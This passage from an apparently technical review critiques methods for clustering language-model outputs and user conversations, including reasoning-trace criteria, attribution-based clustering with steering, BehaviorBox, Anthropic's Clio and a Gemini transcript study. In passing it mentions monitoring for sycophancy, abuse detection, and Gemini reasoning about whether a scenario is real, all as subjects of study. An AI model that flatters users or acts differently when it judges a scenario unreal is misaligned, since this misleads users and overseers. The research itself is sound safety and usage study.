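A third approach needs no activations, so it also works on models whose weights are secret, as long as their traces are visible. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to read answers from three reasoning models and suggest criteria for classifying them. Each criterion is a pair of opposites, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". This produced 4,057 criteria, many of them redundant. The researchers embedded each criterion's text, clustered the embeddings hierarchically, and chose the number of clusters by silhouette score.

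The criteria formed six clusters, and the most central criterion in each became a category: analytical perspective, scope of approach, reasoning type, idea development, verification focus and clarification approach. GPT-4o then labelled every answer with one of the two sides of each category. Because the clustering groups criteria generated by GPT-4o rather than the answers themselves, a distinction that GPT-4o never generates cannot become a category.

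Lee and colleagues compared their six criteria with the four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues. Between two of the models, R1-Distill-32B and s1.1-32B, the four behaviours gave one statistically significant difference in 12 comparisons, while the six criteria gave 13 in 18. The largest effects were about 0.4 standard deviations for the criteria and 0.1 for the behaviours. In a human evaluation of 100 answers, people judged the analysis by the four behaviours reasonable in 51 per cent of cases, and the new method's stages reasonable in 92 to 97 per cent.

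These results may not be a fair test of the fixed list, although they look decisive. By Lee and colleagues' labels, only 25 to 30 per cent of the answers contained verification, which seems very low for models known for checking their work. In a related model that the team trained on open-ended questions, the word "wait" appeared nearly nine times per answer. If the labels missed most of the checking, people were right to find the analysis unreasonable, but the problem was the labelling rather than the list.

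Some labels for the new criteria also look doubtful. If Lee and colleagues describe the published ratios correctly, only 10 to 13 per cent of the answers to competition mathematics problems were deductive, and the rest were inductive. Mathematics is mostly deduction, so either the labels are wrong or the columns are reversed. The human evaluation is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because each answer went to just one of four annotators, who could only say yes or no to whether an analysis was relevant and reasonable. An annotator may well accept "top-down" or "sequential" as reasonable for almost any answer.

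Lee and colleagues also conclude that the criteria depend more on the test questions than on the model. Instruction-following tasks produced a new criterion about understanding the user, and safety tests produced criteria about ethics and risk, which a fixed list would have missed. When they repeated the process with models that had no reasoning training, the criteria were much the same. Another possible reason for this similarity is that GPT-4o proposed the criteria every time.

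A practical test gives the labels better support. Lee and colleagues took questions that a model had answered badly and asked them again, telling the model to use the strategies most likely to succeed on each question. This fixed between 17.5 and 68.5 per cent of the answers, depending on the test, compared with 10 to 47 per cent for a second try without instructions. Random strategies did little better than none, so the labels seem to contain information about which strategies work.

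*Your thoughts tell who you are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the four behaviours with features proposed by a language model. In its method, LOT, the language model compares traces from two reasoning models and describes how they differ. A simple classifier uses these descriptions as features to guess which model wrote a trace, and whenever it guesses wrong, the language model proposes more. LOT found habits that no standard list includes, such as "visualising" a molecule by writing out its structural formula. It distinguished large models from small ones 11.7 per cent more accurately, on average, than a classifier based on the four behaviours.

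LOT has an advantage because it keeps adding features until it can distinguish the models, while Gandhi and colleagues chose their four behaviours for another purpose. Even so, on one set of mathematics problems, the four behaviours distinguished the largest model from three of the smaller ones about as well as LOT did. This suggests that an expert-chosen list can do about as well as LOT on the kind of task the list was made for.

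## Sampled answers grouped by meaning and by mechanism

Clustering a language model's answers on text embeddings alone can group similar answers that the model reached in different ways, while clustering on its internals alone can group answers that mean different things. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) therefore described each answer both by its meaning and by the internal units that pushed the model towards it, and clustered on the two descriptions together.

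Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and 300 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. For each question, they sampled 500 different answers of up to 20 tokens. They clustered the answers to each question separately, whereas the gradient method of Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions from across a whole dataset. Answers the model was more likely to write counted for more in the clustering.

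The team represented each answer's meaning with the embedding model EmbeddingGemma. The model takes the question and answer together as input, and the embedding is the average of its activations over the answer's tokens. They scaled every embedding to length 1.

### How the attribution vector works

The second description, the attribution vector, relies on a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Every layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes one token at a time. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. Only a few of the transcoder's latents are active for any given token, and each adds its own direction to the predicted output.

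Cho and colleagues compute the vector in four steps.

1. Run the model on the question and record the activity $h_j$ of the latents. The index $j$ stands for one latent, in one layer, at one token of the question.
2. For each token of the answer, take its logit, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Subtract the average logit of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary to get $\tilde\ell_t$.
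3. Calculate how fast $\tilde\ell_t$ would rise if the latent became more active, and multiply this by the latent's activity.
4. Average the results over the $T$ tokens of the answer.

$$a[j] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde\ell_t}{\partial h_j}$$

Suppose a latent has an activity of 2 and the answer has two tokens. If extra activity would raise the first token's score by 0.3 per unit and lower the second's by 0.1 per unit, the latent's entry is (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. A positive entry means the latent raised the answer's token scores on average, and a negative entry means it lowered them.

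The vector estimates only direct effects and ignores the influence of the answer's earlier words on its later ones. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, Cho and colleagues found that this influence grew to match the question's at around the 25th token. Leaving it out therefore matters less for answers of 20 tokens than for long ones.

A difference in "mechanism" may also mean less than the word suggests. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so the latents on the question's tokens are equally active whichever answer follows. The vectors for two answers to the same question differ only because the same latents promote different words. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording will therefore tend to have somewhat different vectors, even if there is no deeper difference between them.

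### Tidy by one description, untidy by the other

To compare the two descriptions, the team ran k-means on each separately and computed silhouette scores for every clustering under both. Clusters that scored well on meaning could score poorly on mechanism, and vice versa. In their three-answer example, the first two answers have similar meanings but different attribution vectors, while the second and third have different meanings but similar attribution vectors.

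Some drop in the score was to be expected, because k-means fits its clusters to only one of the two descriptions. The comparison still shows that embeddings and attribution vectors can't replace each other, though not which gives better categories.

### One score for both descriptions

Instead of choosing between the descriptions, Cho and colleagues look for the clustering with the lowest value of

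$$\mathcal{L} = H + \beta_e D_e + \beta_a D_a$$

$H$, called the rate, penalizes having many clusters. If cluster $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the total probability, then $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. $H$ is 0 for a single cluster, 0.69 for two equal ones and 2.30 for ten equal ones.

The meaning distortion, $D_e$, is the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and the centre of its cluster. The mechanism distortion, $D_a$, is the average distance between an answer's attribution vector and the centre of its cluster. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries, and the centre is the median of each entry across the cluster, so a few extreme entries have less influence.

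Two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, control the weights on meaning, $\beta_e = \gamma\beta$, and mechanism, $\beta_a = (1-\gamma)\beta$. A higher $\beta$ penalizes distortion more heavily relative to extra clusters, so the method returns more clusters. The setting $\gamma$ divides the weight between the two descriptions, from only mechanism at $\gamma = 0$ to only meaning at $\gamma = 1$.

The method starts with all the answers in one cluster. It then repeatedly assigns answers to clusters, updates the centres, and splits or removes a cluster if doing so lowers $\mathcal{L}$. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters directly. As with k-means, the result may not be the best possible.

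An answer goes to the cluster with the lowest value of

$$-\log p_k + \beta_e \times (\text{meaning distance}) + \beta_a \times (\text{mechanism distance})$$

Changing $\gamma$ can move an answer from one cluster to another, as an invented example shows. Clusters P and Q are the same size, and $\beta$ is 1. The answer is closer to P in meaning (a squared distance of 0.1, against 0.5 for Q) but closer to Q in mechanism (10, against 12 for P).

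| $\gamma$ | Cost of joining P | Cost of joining Q | The answer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 + 0.05 + 6.00 = 6.74 | 0.69 + 0.25 + 5.00 = 5.94 | Q |
| 0.9 | 0.69 + 0.09 + 1.20 = 1.98 | 0.69 + 0.45 + 1.00 = 2.14 | P |

Cluster size also affects the assignment. If P held 90 per cent of the probability and Q 10 per cent, the first term would be 0.11 for P and 2.30 for Q, and the answer would join P even with $\gamma$ at 0.5 (6.16 against 7.55). If $\beta$ were then raised to 3, the answer would return to Q, because the distances would again outweigh the penalty for joining a small cluster.

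### Who sets the weights

In the invented example, the answer switches clusters when $\gamma$ is about 0.83 rather than 0.5. The example's distances are about as large as the real ones, and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 is also far from an equal split in the real data. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the average meaning distortion was 0.18 and the average mechanism distortion was 9.15. Meaning therefore contributed about 2 per cent of the weighted distortion, and $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.98 for the two contributions to be equal. The four agent runs had the same problem, where steps outweighed edits because steps covered a wider range.

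Raising $\gamma$ also reduces the number of clusters, so the two settings don't work independently. With everything in one cluster, the meaning distortion was only about 0.26. Removing all of it would lower $\mathcal{L}$ by at most 0.29 in the reported settings, while dividing the answers into two equal clusters would raise $\mathcal{L}$ by 0.69. On a typical question, an even split therefore could not lower $\mathcal{L}$ through differences in meaning alone. When $\gamma$ was 0.9 and $\beta$ was 0.5, the method returned one cluster.

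Cho and colleagues chose the weights themselves. For the main experiments, they tried a range of values and reported the results for each. For a later test on reasoning steps, they used a $\beta$ of 0.75 and a $\gamma$ of 0.7 because these gave a usable number of clusters. That doesn't establish how much meaning should count compared with mechanism. Dividing each distortion by its value for a single cluster would at least put the two on a similar scale.

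One of their examples suggests that mechanism, or perhaps wording, strongly dominates the clustering. They clustered 500 answers to "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" with $\gamma$ at 0.5. The model made up many artists, but the three clusters at the lowest $\beta$ differed in style. One had solo artists with the song title in bold, another had bands with some extra description, and the third had plainly formatted answers. Raising $\beta$ gave five clusters and then nine. The bands, for example, split into lists of a supergroup's members and descriptions of a band's genre.

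The team takes this to mean that the model's recall of facts varies on a finer scale than its sentence style. A simpler explanation could also be that attribution vectors depend on the exact tokens in an answer, and many answers share formatting and sentence patterns but name different people. A different $\gamma$, or a list of the names, would have been more useful for finding out which artists the model might name.

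### Lower distortion in 94 per cent of settings

Cho and colleagues compared their joint clusters with two sets of k-means clusters, one based on meaning alone and one on mechanism alone. For each setting, they chose the number of k-means clusters that brought $H$ closest to that of the joint clusters. The joint clusters had the lowest mixed distortion, $\gamma D_e + (1-\gamma)D_a$, in 94 per cent of settings.

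With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the results were as follows.

| Clustering | Rate $H$ | Meaning distortion | Mechanism distortion | Mixed distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 | 4.66 |
| K-means on meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 | 21.10 |
| K-means on mechanism | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 | 14.83 |

Unlike k-means, the joint method is designed to make this mixed distortion small, so its lower distortion is weak evidence that its clusters are better. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the mechanism part of the distortion. To the two decimal places reported, the joint clusters never had a lower meaning distortion than the clusters from k-means on mechanism alone.

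The size of the joint method's advantage over k-means is also suspicious. The joint method's mechanism distortion was 18.85 when it put every answer in one cluster, while k-means never scored below 24.7, even with more clusters. Dividing data into more groups can't increase the distortion if each group has the best possible centre, so much of the difference must come from how the centres or distances were calculated. K-means uses averages as centres, while the joint method uses medians, which suit this distance better. Using averages could roughly double the distortion, but some k-means clusterings scored above 50, which is more than double 18.85, so there may be another difference too.

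The joint method also had the lowest mixed distortion in every reported setting on 209 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With a different model, Gemma3-4B, k-means on mechanism alone did better than the joint method in four of the nine settings.

### Steering with one answer from each cluster

The team's steering experiments are a more independent test because they change what happens inside the model. If the answers in a cluster share a mechanism, strengthening the latents behind one answer should also make the others more likely.

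For each cluster, Cho and colleagues took the most central answer and picked the 5 or 10 latents with the largest entries in its attribution vector. They then ran the model on the question again and changed the activity of these latents, each at its own layer and token:

$$\Delta h_j = \varepsilon \, h_j \, \mathrm{sign}(a[j])$$

At full strength ($\varepsilon = 1$), this doubles the latents that favour the answer and switches off those that oppose it. Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ does the opposite. The team tried six strengths, measured the change in the adjusted logits of ten answers from the cluster, and reported the correlation between the strength and the change. A value of 1 would mean the cluster's answers always gained support as the strength increased.

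They compared this with using a random answer from the same cluster instead of the most central one, and with using the central answers of k-means clusters based on meaning alone. The table gives the range of rank correlations over the settings tested. The AmbigQA figures are for steering both the latents that favour an answer and those that oppose it.

| Questions and model | Joint cluster, central answer | Joint cluster, random answer | Meaning cluster, central answer |
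|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.22 to 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.04 |
| AmbigQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.83 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-4B | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

In the first three rows, steering worked for the joint clusters but hardly at all for the meaning clusters. This is fairly good evidence that answers with similar meanings often depend on different latents. But steering failed for every kind of cluster on MMLU with Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models.

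On Qwen3-4B, the central answer did no better than a random one, as one would expect if the members of a cluster are very similar in mechanism. Cho and colleagues found that answers in the same cluster shared about 93 per cent of their top five latents. Comparing the central answer with a random one mainly tests whether the central answer is a good representative. Whether the cluster is coherent depends on how well either answer transfers to the other members.

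The team also examined two clusters of answers to a question about a television series. One was mostly about who paid for the programme. Doubling the latents that supported its central answer, "funded through the production budget", raised the scores of all the other answers tested, by 0.598 on average. Doubling those of a random answer from the cluster, which described the series as a spin-off, raised them by only 0.068. The random answer clearly differed in meaning from the rest, so the cluster contained mixed meanings even though the clustering gave meaning some weight.

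Steering is not fully independent of the clustering, because the method uses the same attribution vectors to form the clusters and to choose which latents to change. These vectors estimate how much each latent supports an answer, so changing the chosen latents should affect answers with nearly the same vector. The experiment therefore tests whether the estimates correctly predict the effects of intervening more than it tests whether the clusters are the right ones. The estimates were mostly correct.

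The team did not run the most useful comparison, which was to steer with k-means clusters based on mechanism alone. Those clusters might have responded just as well, because mechanism had most of the weight. The results therefore can't show that adding meaning helped.

Cho and colleagues also tested a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on mathematics problems. They sampled 64 versions of each reasoning step, clustered them, and steered latents in the earlier steps. The correlation between steering one step and changes in a later step averaged only 0.13, and most of the effect came from the first step. Steering the first step had a correlation of 0.64 with changes in the second step and 0.27 with changes in the twelfth, while the correlations for most other pairs of steps were close to zero.

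Even where steering works, someone still has to interpret the clusters. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to name theirs, because one cluster can mix an answer's content with its formatting and degree of hedging. The method also takes a lot of compute because it needs gradients for every sampled answer, and longer questions or answers take more.

### Adding two models' performance to an embedding

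Cho and colleagues calculate a separate distance for each description and add the distances. Another way to combine different kinds of information is to put all the numbers into one list, as *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) does to find the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another.

The items are words in context, about 80 million of them from web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Each word gets 770 features. The first 768 are an embedding of the word in its context from the Longformer model, and the last two are the probabilities that the two language models gave the word. Words should be close together if they have similar uses and each language model gives them similar probabilities.

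The embedding has 768 numbers and the probabilities only two, so the embedding would outweigh them. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scaled up the probabilities until they made up 70 per cent of the list's total magnitude. They chose this figure after trying five values on a smaller sample. As the share rose, the words in a group were more consistent in which model was ahead, but at high values the groups depended on the probabilities alone and the words had little in common. At 90 per cent, 60.5 per cent of the groups were also empty, compared with 4.5 per cent at 70. Tjuatja and Neubig justify their choice more clearly than Cho and colleagues justify $\gamma$, though they still had to judge how much coherence to give up.

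The groups come from a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 latents, trained on the joined lists. A word can activate many latents, so it can belong to several groups. For each latent, Tjuatja and Neubig grouped the words that activated it most, up to 50, and kept the group only if the two models clearly differed on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the labels, which the researchers corrected by hand or discarded.

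One study compared models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. In both families, the larger model was better at dialect and non-standard spelling. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted text much worse overall than the original, but it was better in 17 of the 26 groups, including one for "were" after "if you". Comparing Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most groups, even though their overall scores were almost equal, so an average can hide many differences that cancel out.

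However, the number of groups is only a rough guide. Four of the groups in which the smaller OLMo model beat the larger one describe the same kind of reference to original illustrations in a file's details. Different random seeds also gave partly different groups. Tjuatja and Neubig think the different sets may all be valid and suggest combining them, but the number of groups would then depend on how many times someone ran the method.

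They also tested some groups on new text. They picked eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", from the comparison of the larger Llama and OLMo models, and predicted which model would write each one more often. They then compared 500 freely written texts from each model. Six predictions held at the usual level of statistical significance, and three of those would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight strings at once.

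This is a good check because the models' own texts weren't used to form the groups. One of the two failures was "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which didn't appear in any of the texts. In a larger set of 5,000 texts from each model, it appeared 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's, as predicted. But the strings were chosen because they were easy to count, so the test provides little evidence about the vaguer groups, such as words for "influence, vulnerability, persuasiveness, and power in conflict".

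## Conversations grouped by answers to written questions

A company studying how people use its chatbot could sort conversations by subject, by what each person wanted, by how well things went or by whether anyone broke the rules. An embedding of a whole conversation mixes all of these into one list of numbers, so a researcher can't easily group conversations by just one of them. Anthropic instead asked a question about every conversation and clustered the answers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool that does this, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

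Each question is a facet. Clio works in six steps.

1. A researcher writes a facet, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"
2. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
3. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers.
4. K-means groups the answers.
5. A larger Claude model names each cluster. It reads 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name can tell them apart.
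6. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings, which gives a tree that analysts can browse.

Clio's features are the 768 numbers, and the facet controls what information goes into them. A person chooses the question, but the embedding model determines which answers count as similar, so the features are partly expert-chosen and partly data-driven.

The answer to some facets is a number or a choice from a fixed set of options. Clio just counts these answers, and analysts can compare the counts across the clusters from another facet.

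Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, although they think conversations vary continuously rather than falling into separate types. In Hennig's terms, the clusters are mainly a convenient way to divide the conversations. There can be many thousands of clusters, but Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated abuse they could commit before it formed a cluster.

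In a sample of one million conversations from October 2024, the largest group was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 per cent. The small clusters included requests for Claude to run tabletop role-playing games. Clio also revealed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

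Tamkin and colleagues also compared two facets. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and checked each cluster's average rating against how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and were often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

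### The same conversations under two facets

An invented example shows how the facet changes the groups. Suppose Claude gives these answers about four conversations.

| Conversation | What task is the user working on? | How does the user respond when something goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fixing a Python program | Supplies the missing information |
| B | Fixing a web page | Changes the subject |
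| C | Writing to a landlord about repairs | Supplies the missing information |
| D | Disputing a rent increase with a landlord | Changes the subject |

The first facet groups A with B and C with D, while the second groups A with C and B with D. The groupings differ because the embedding model receives only Claude's answers, not the conversations. As long as Claude keeps to the question, other details of a conversation don't affect the clusters. If its answer for A under the second facet were "Pastes in the missing Python error message", the answer would include information about the task, which could move A closer to other programming conversations.

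Facets show the same independence in real conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude conversations with 17 facets, including one that described the user's request and another that sorted conversations by how much control the human kept. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 58.7 per cent of conversations about making presentation slides, but in only 4.9 per cent of those about personal medical questions. Nearly every type of task still included conversations at all levels of control, so grouping by task would not have separated conversations by level of control.

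### The original validation

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning. Claude then invented narrower topics within each category, wrote opening messages in 15 languages with varied lengths and tones, and continued the conversations, producing 19,476 in total.

Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing their categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the one that fitted best. This put 94 per cent of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92 per cent in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because some categories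 overlapped and partly because Claude was evasive, both when it wrote the conversations and when it summarised them.

The 94 per cent score shows that the clusters rarely mixed subjects from different categories. It doesn't show that Clio would have found the 20 categories by itself, because the researchers supplied them. The score also doesn't reveal excessive splitting, because 2,000 tiny clusters could score as well as 200 larger ones if each stayed within one category. When Clio built its own broad categories, the researchers judged most of them sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

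Artificial conversations are probably easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each of them to fit one topic. The researchers therefore also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate. The main failures were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the subjects discussed. The researchers also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

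These are good results for sorting by subject. Some facets, such as whether Claude flattered the user, require a much harder judgement, and neither the artificial data nor the review of clusters tested anything like that. The closest test compared the concern ratings with human ratings of the same 200 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84.

### Outside experts write the facets

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups write their own facets: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding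 agent.

The researchers saw only the names, descriptions and sizes of the groups, never the conversations. They tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford have published their method in the most detail. They each proposed themes from earlier research on collaboration, then agreed on a list of facets. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The model agreed with them 56 per cent of the time at first, so they rewrote the questions until agreement on those conversations reached 100 per cent.

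The improvement shows how much the wording matters, but the 100 per cent score is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations because the team had adjusted the questions to fit these ones. Even on ten new conversations, a facet that was right only 74 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score.

Shao and colleagues next ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the answers varied. They calculated $H$, the quantity Cho and colleagues used as their rate, with $p_k$ now the share of answers that were option $k$, and divided it by $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of options. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The four facets they report scored between 0.75 and 0.80. A low score can help identify a useless facet, but the score doesn't measure whether the answers are right, since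 answers chosen at random would score about 1.

The politeness facet gave a lopsided result. On the Claude conversations, 81.5 per cent of users counted as "blunt" and 11.6 per cent as "neutral", for a score of about 0.40. The definitions may explain much of this. "Blunt" covered bare requests with no softening language, while "neutral" covered a matter-of-fact tone without the usual polite phrases. A request such as "Translate this into French" fits both, so slightly rewording the definitions could probably move a large share of users from one group to the other.

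### What the three groups found

Shao and colleagues wanted to know whether people trust AI with important work. They defined a task as consequential if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or had a large internal impact, and as high-stakes if mistakes could have severe consequences. Of the conversations that contained a task to assess, 44 per cent were consequential and 12 per cent high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences.

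Another 34 per cent of the conversations, such as casual chats and simple questions, had no such task. Conversations with consequential or high-stakes tasks therefore made up about 37 per cent of the total. Anthropic gives the result as over half of Claude conversations, which is true only of conversations that had a task.

A second facet provides a partial check. Its first question was whether each conversation involved a high-stakes task, and Claude answered yes for 7.8 per cent. The first facet's 12 per cent equals about 7.9 per cent of all conversations. Claude therefore seems to apply the definition consistently, but this doesn't show whether a person would agree with its answers.

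The team also reports that humans led the work in 72 per cent of conversations. In these cases Claude chose the option named "human leads, AI assists", which was defined to mean that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". But a person can supply necessary input without leading the work, for example by describing a rash and asking what it might be. Some of the 72 per cent may be conversations of this kind, which could also explain why so few medical conversations counted as AI working alone.

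Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, appeared in 49.7 per cent of conversations. In 42 per cent of these cases, the user and Claude both contributed to the problem, typically because the user gave too little detail and Claude guessed wrong. Users actively tried to fix the problem 78.7 per cent of the time. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5 per cent of the conversations ended productively.

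The Oxford group studied how people feel when they use Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. Anthropic reports early results in which users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back more when it refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged when it behaved eccentrically. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. However, Claude judged both sides of each conversation from the same text. A friendly exchange might lead it to rate itself as warm and the user as positive, which would create some correlation even if the user felt quite different.

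METR asked how much time coding agents save. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier study, defines the quantity as

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

A task that would take four hours without AI and takes one hour with it has a time savings factor of 4. In the pilot, Claude estimated the time without AI, and METR compared this with the time the work actually took. It found preliminarily that newer models save considerably more time. Claude's estimates also correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers.

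Correlation doesn't test whether Claude's time estimates are systematically too high or too low. If Claude's estimates were all double the true times, they would correlate perfectly with the truth, but every time savings factor would be twice as large as it should be. A comparison between two models would still be valid, because the doubling would affect both. But it would be misleading if people gave the newer model harder tasks and Claude overestimated hard tasks by more than easy ones.

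### Questions that create their own answers

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes guidance for the company's partners that openly describes the tool's weaknesses. One of the most serious is that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a facet covers users' attitudes to running, and Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running.

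Questions about harm have the same problem. If a facet is "What did Claude do wrong in this conversation?", the answers will include a fault for every conversation, however small, and the clusters will make it look as though things go wrong all the time. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations. The Stanford team followed this advice for friction by asking whether there was any before asking Claude to describe it.

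Cluster names can also sound worse than the conversations they cover. Claude is prompted to describe harmful subjects without hesitation and to slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This is useful for a safety team, which would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem. But ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy", which a reader who sees only the names can't correct for.

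Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before passing on the results, and they removed one of Oxford's facets entirely because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. They did not publish the question's wording. Anthropic says that some questions worked well when tried out on WildChat but gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

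Privacy makes these errors hard to catch. In most clustering studies, a researcher who doubts a category can look at its members, as Merel and colleagues did with videos of the simulated rat. Here, the outside researchers can't read the conversations, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their labels against the Claude data.

The privacy rules also affect which categories exist. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or users, and some published clusters combine small groups that have little in common. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will protect people better but hide more rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues warned that Clio could not detect an isolated case of extreme misuse.

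### Why fixed categories are better for counting

Anthropic advises against using a cluster's size to measure how common a behaviour is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can split it across several clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per facet, although about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

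Suppose 1,000 users in a sample become frustrated. One clustering run might put 700 of them in a cluster named "user frustrated by repeated errors" and spread the rest across other clusters. Another might put 400 in a cluster named "user frustrated by faulty code" and the others in clusters about writing or homework. To someone comparing the two runs, frustration would appear to have fallen sharply even though it hadn't changed.

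Anthropic therefore recommends categorical classifiers for measuring prevalence. Such a classifier sorts every conversation by the same question, with the same options, such as "frustrated", "not frustrated" and "can't tell". The category definitions don't depend on which other conversations are in the sample or on the starting points used for k-means. Researchers can then cluster the conversations within a category to see what it contains.

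Fixed categories don't make the answers correct, but they make the error rate measurable. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations contain some rare behaviour. A classifier detects 90 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other conversations. It will report

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.067$$

or 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true figure. But if researchers have measured the two error rates on conversations that people labelled, they can work backwards:

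$$\frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

This correction cannot be made for a cluster whose boundaries change with every run. It also requires error rates from the same kind of conversation, which the Stanford team did not have for Claude.ai.

An independent record can sometimes replace human labels as a check on a classifier. In its economic research on Claude Code, Anthropic compared a classifier's labels with telemetry, the program's automatic record of its own activity. Telemetry showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the label is usually right when the classifier applies it, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received some other label. Telemetry also can't be used to check labels for frustration or flattery, because it doesn't record them.

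### Letting a language model propose the descriptions

Answers to a written question capture only what the question covers. In a short exploratory project in 2026, researchers tried to avoid this limitation by having a language model pick out what was worth noting in 100,000 transcripts of conversations with Google's Gemini.

The researchers split each transcript into the user's messages, the model's private reasoning and its responses. A language model read one part at a time and listed 10 to 20 short descriptions of anything notable. The researchers embedded the descriptions, clustered them separately for the three parts, and had a language model name each cluster from 100 of its members. This produced about 20,000 categories. Like Lee and colleagues in their work on reasoning traces, they clustered the descriptions rather than the texts, so a transcript can belong to many categories at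 once. This avoids Clio's problem with conversations on several topics.

Many of the categories described specific behaviours that few people would have thought to ask about. Some covered Gemini's reasoning about how many tokens it had left to write, or about whether a scenario was real or a role-play. Others covered reasoning that got stuck in an endless loop.

The researchers still influenced the results through their prompt. They included more than 20 examples, such as "Sycophantic response", "Backtracks in reasoning" and "Uses emojis", and asked for descriptions that were interesting, distinct and neither too broad nor too narrow. They told the model not to rely too heavily on the examples, but they didn't test how other examples would change the categories. The categories are also poor evidence of how common a behaviour is, because a model asked for interesting descriptions will tend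 to mention odd remarks and leave out routine ones.

The team's evaluation of the clusters was light. A language model rated how interesting each category would be to a safety researcher, and the team thought even the low-rated ones described coherent behaviour. They didn't compare the clusters with known groups or with clusters from another method.

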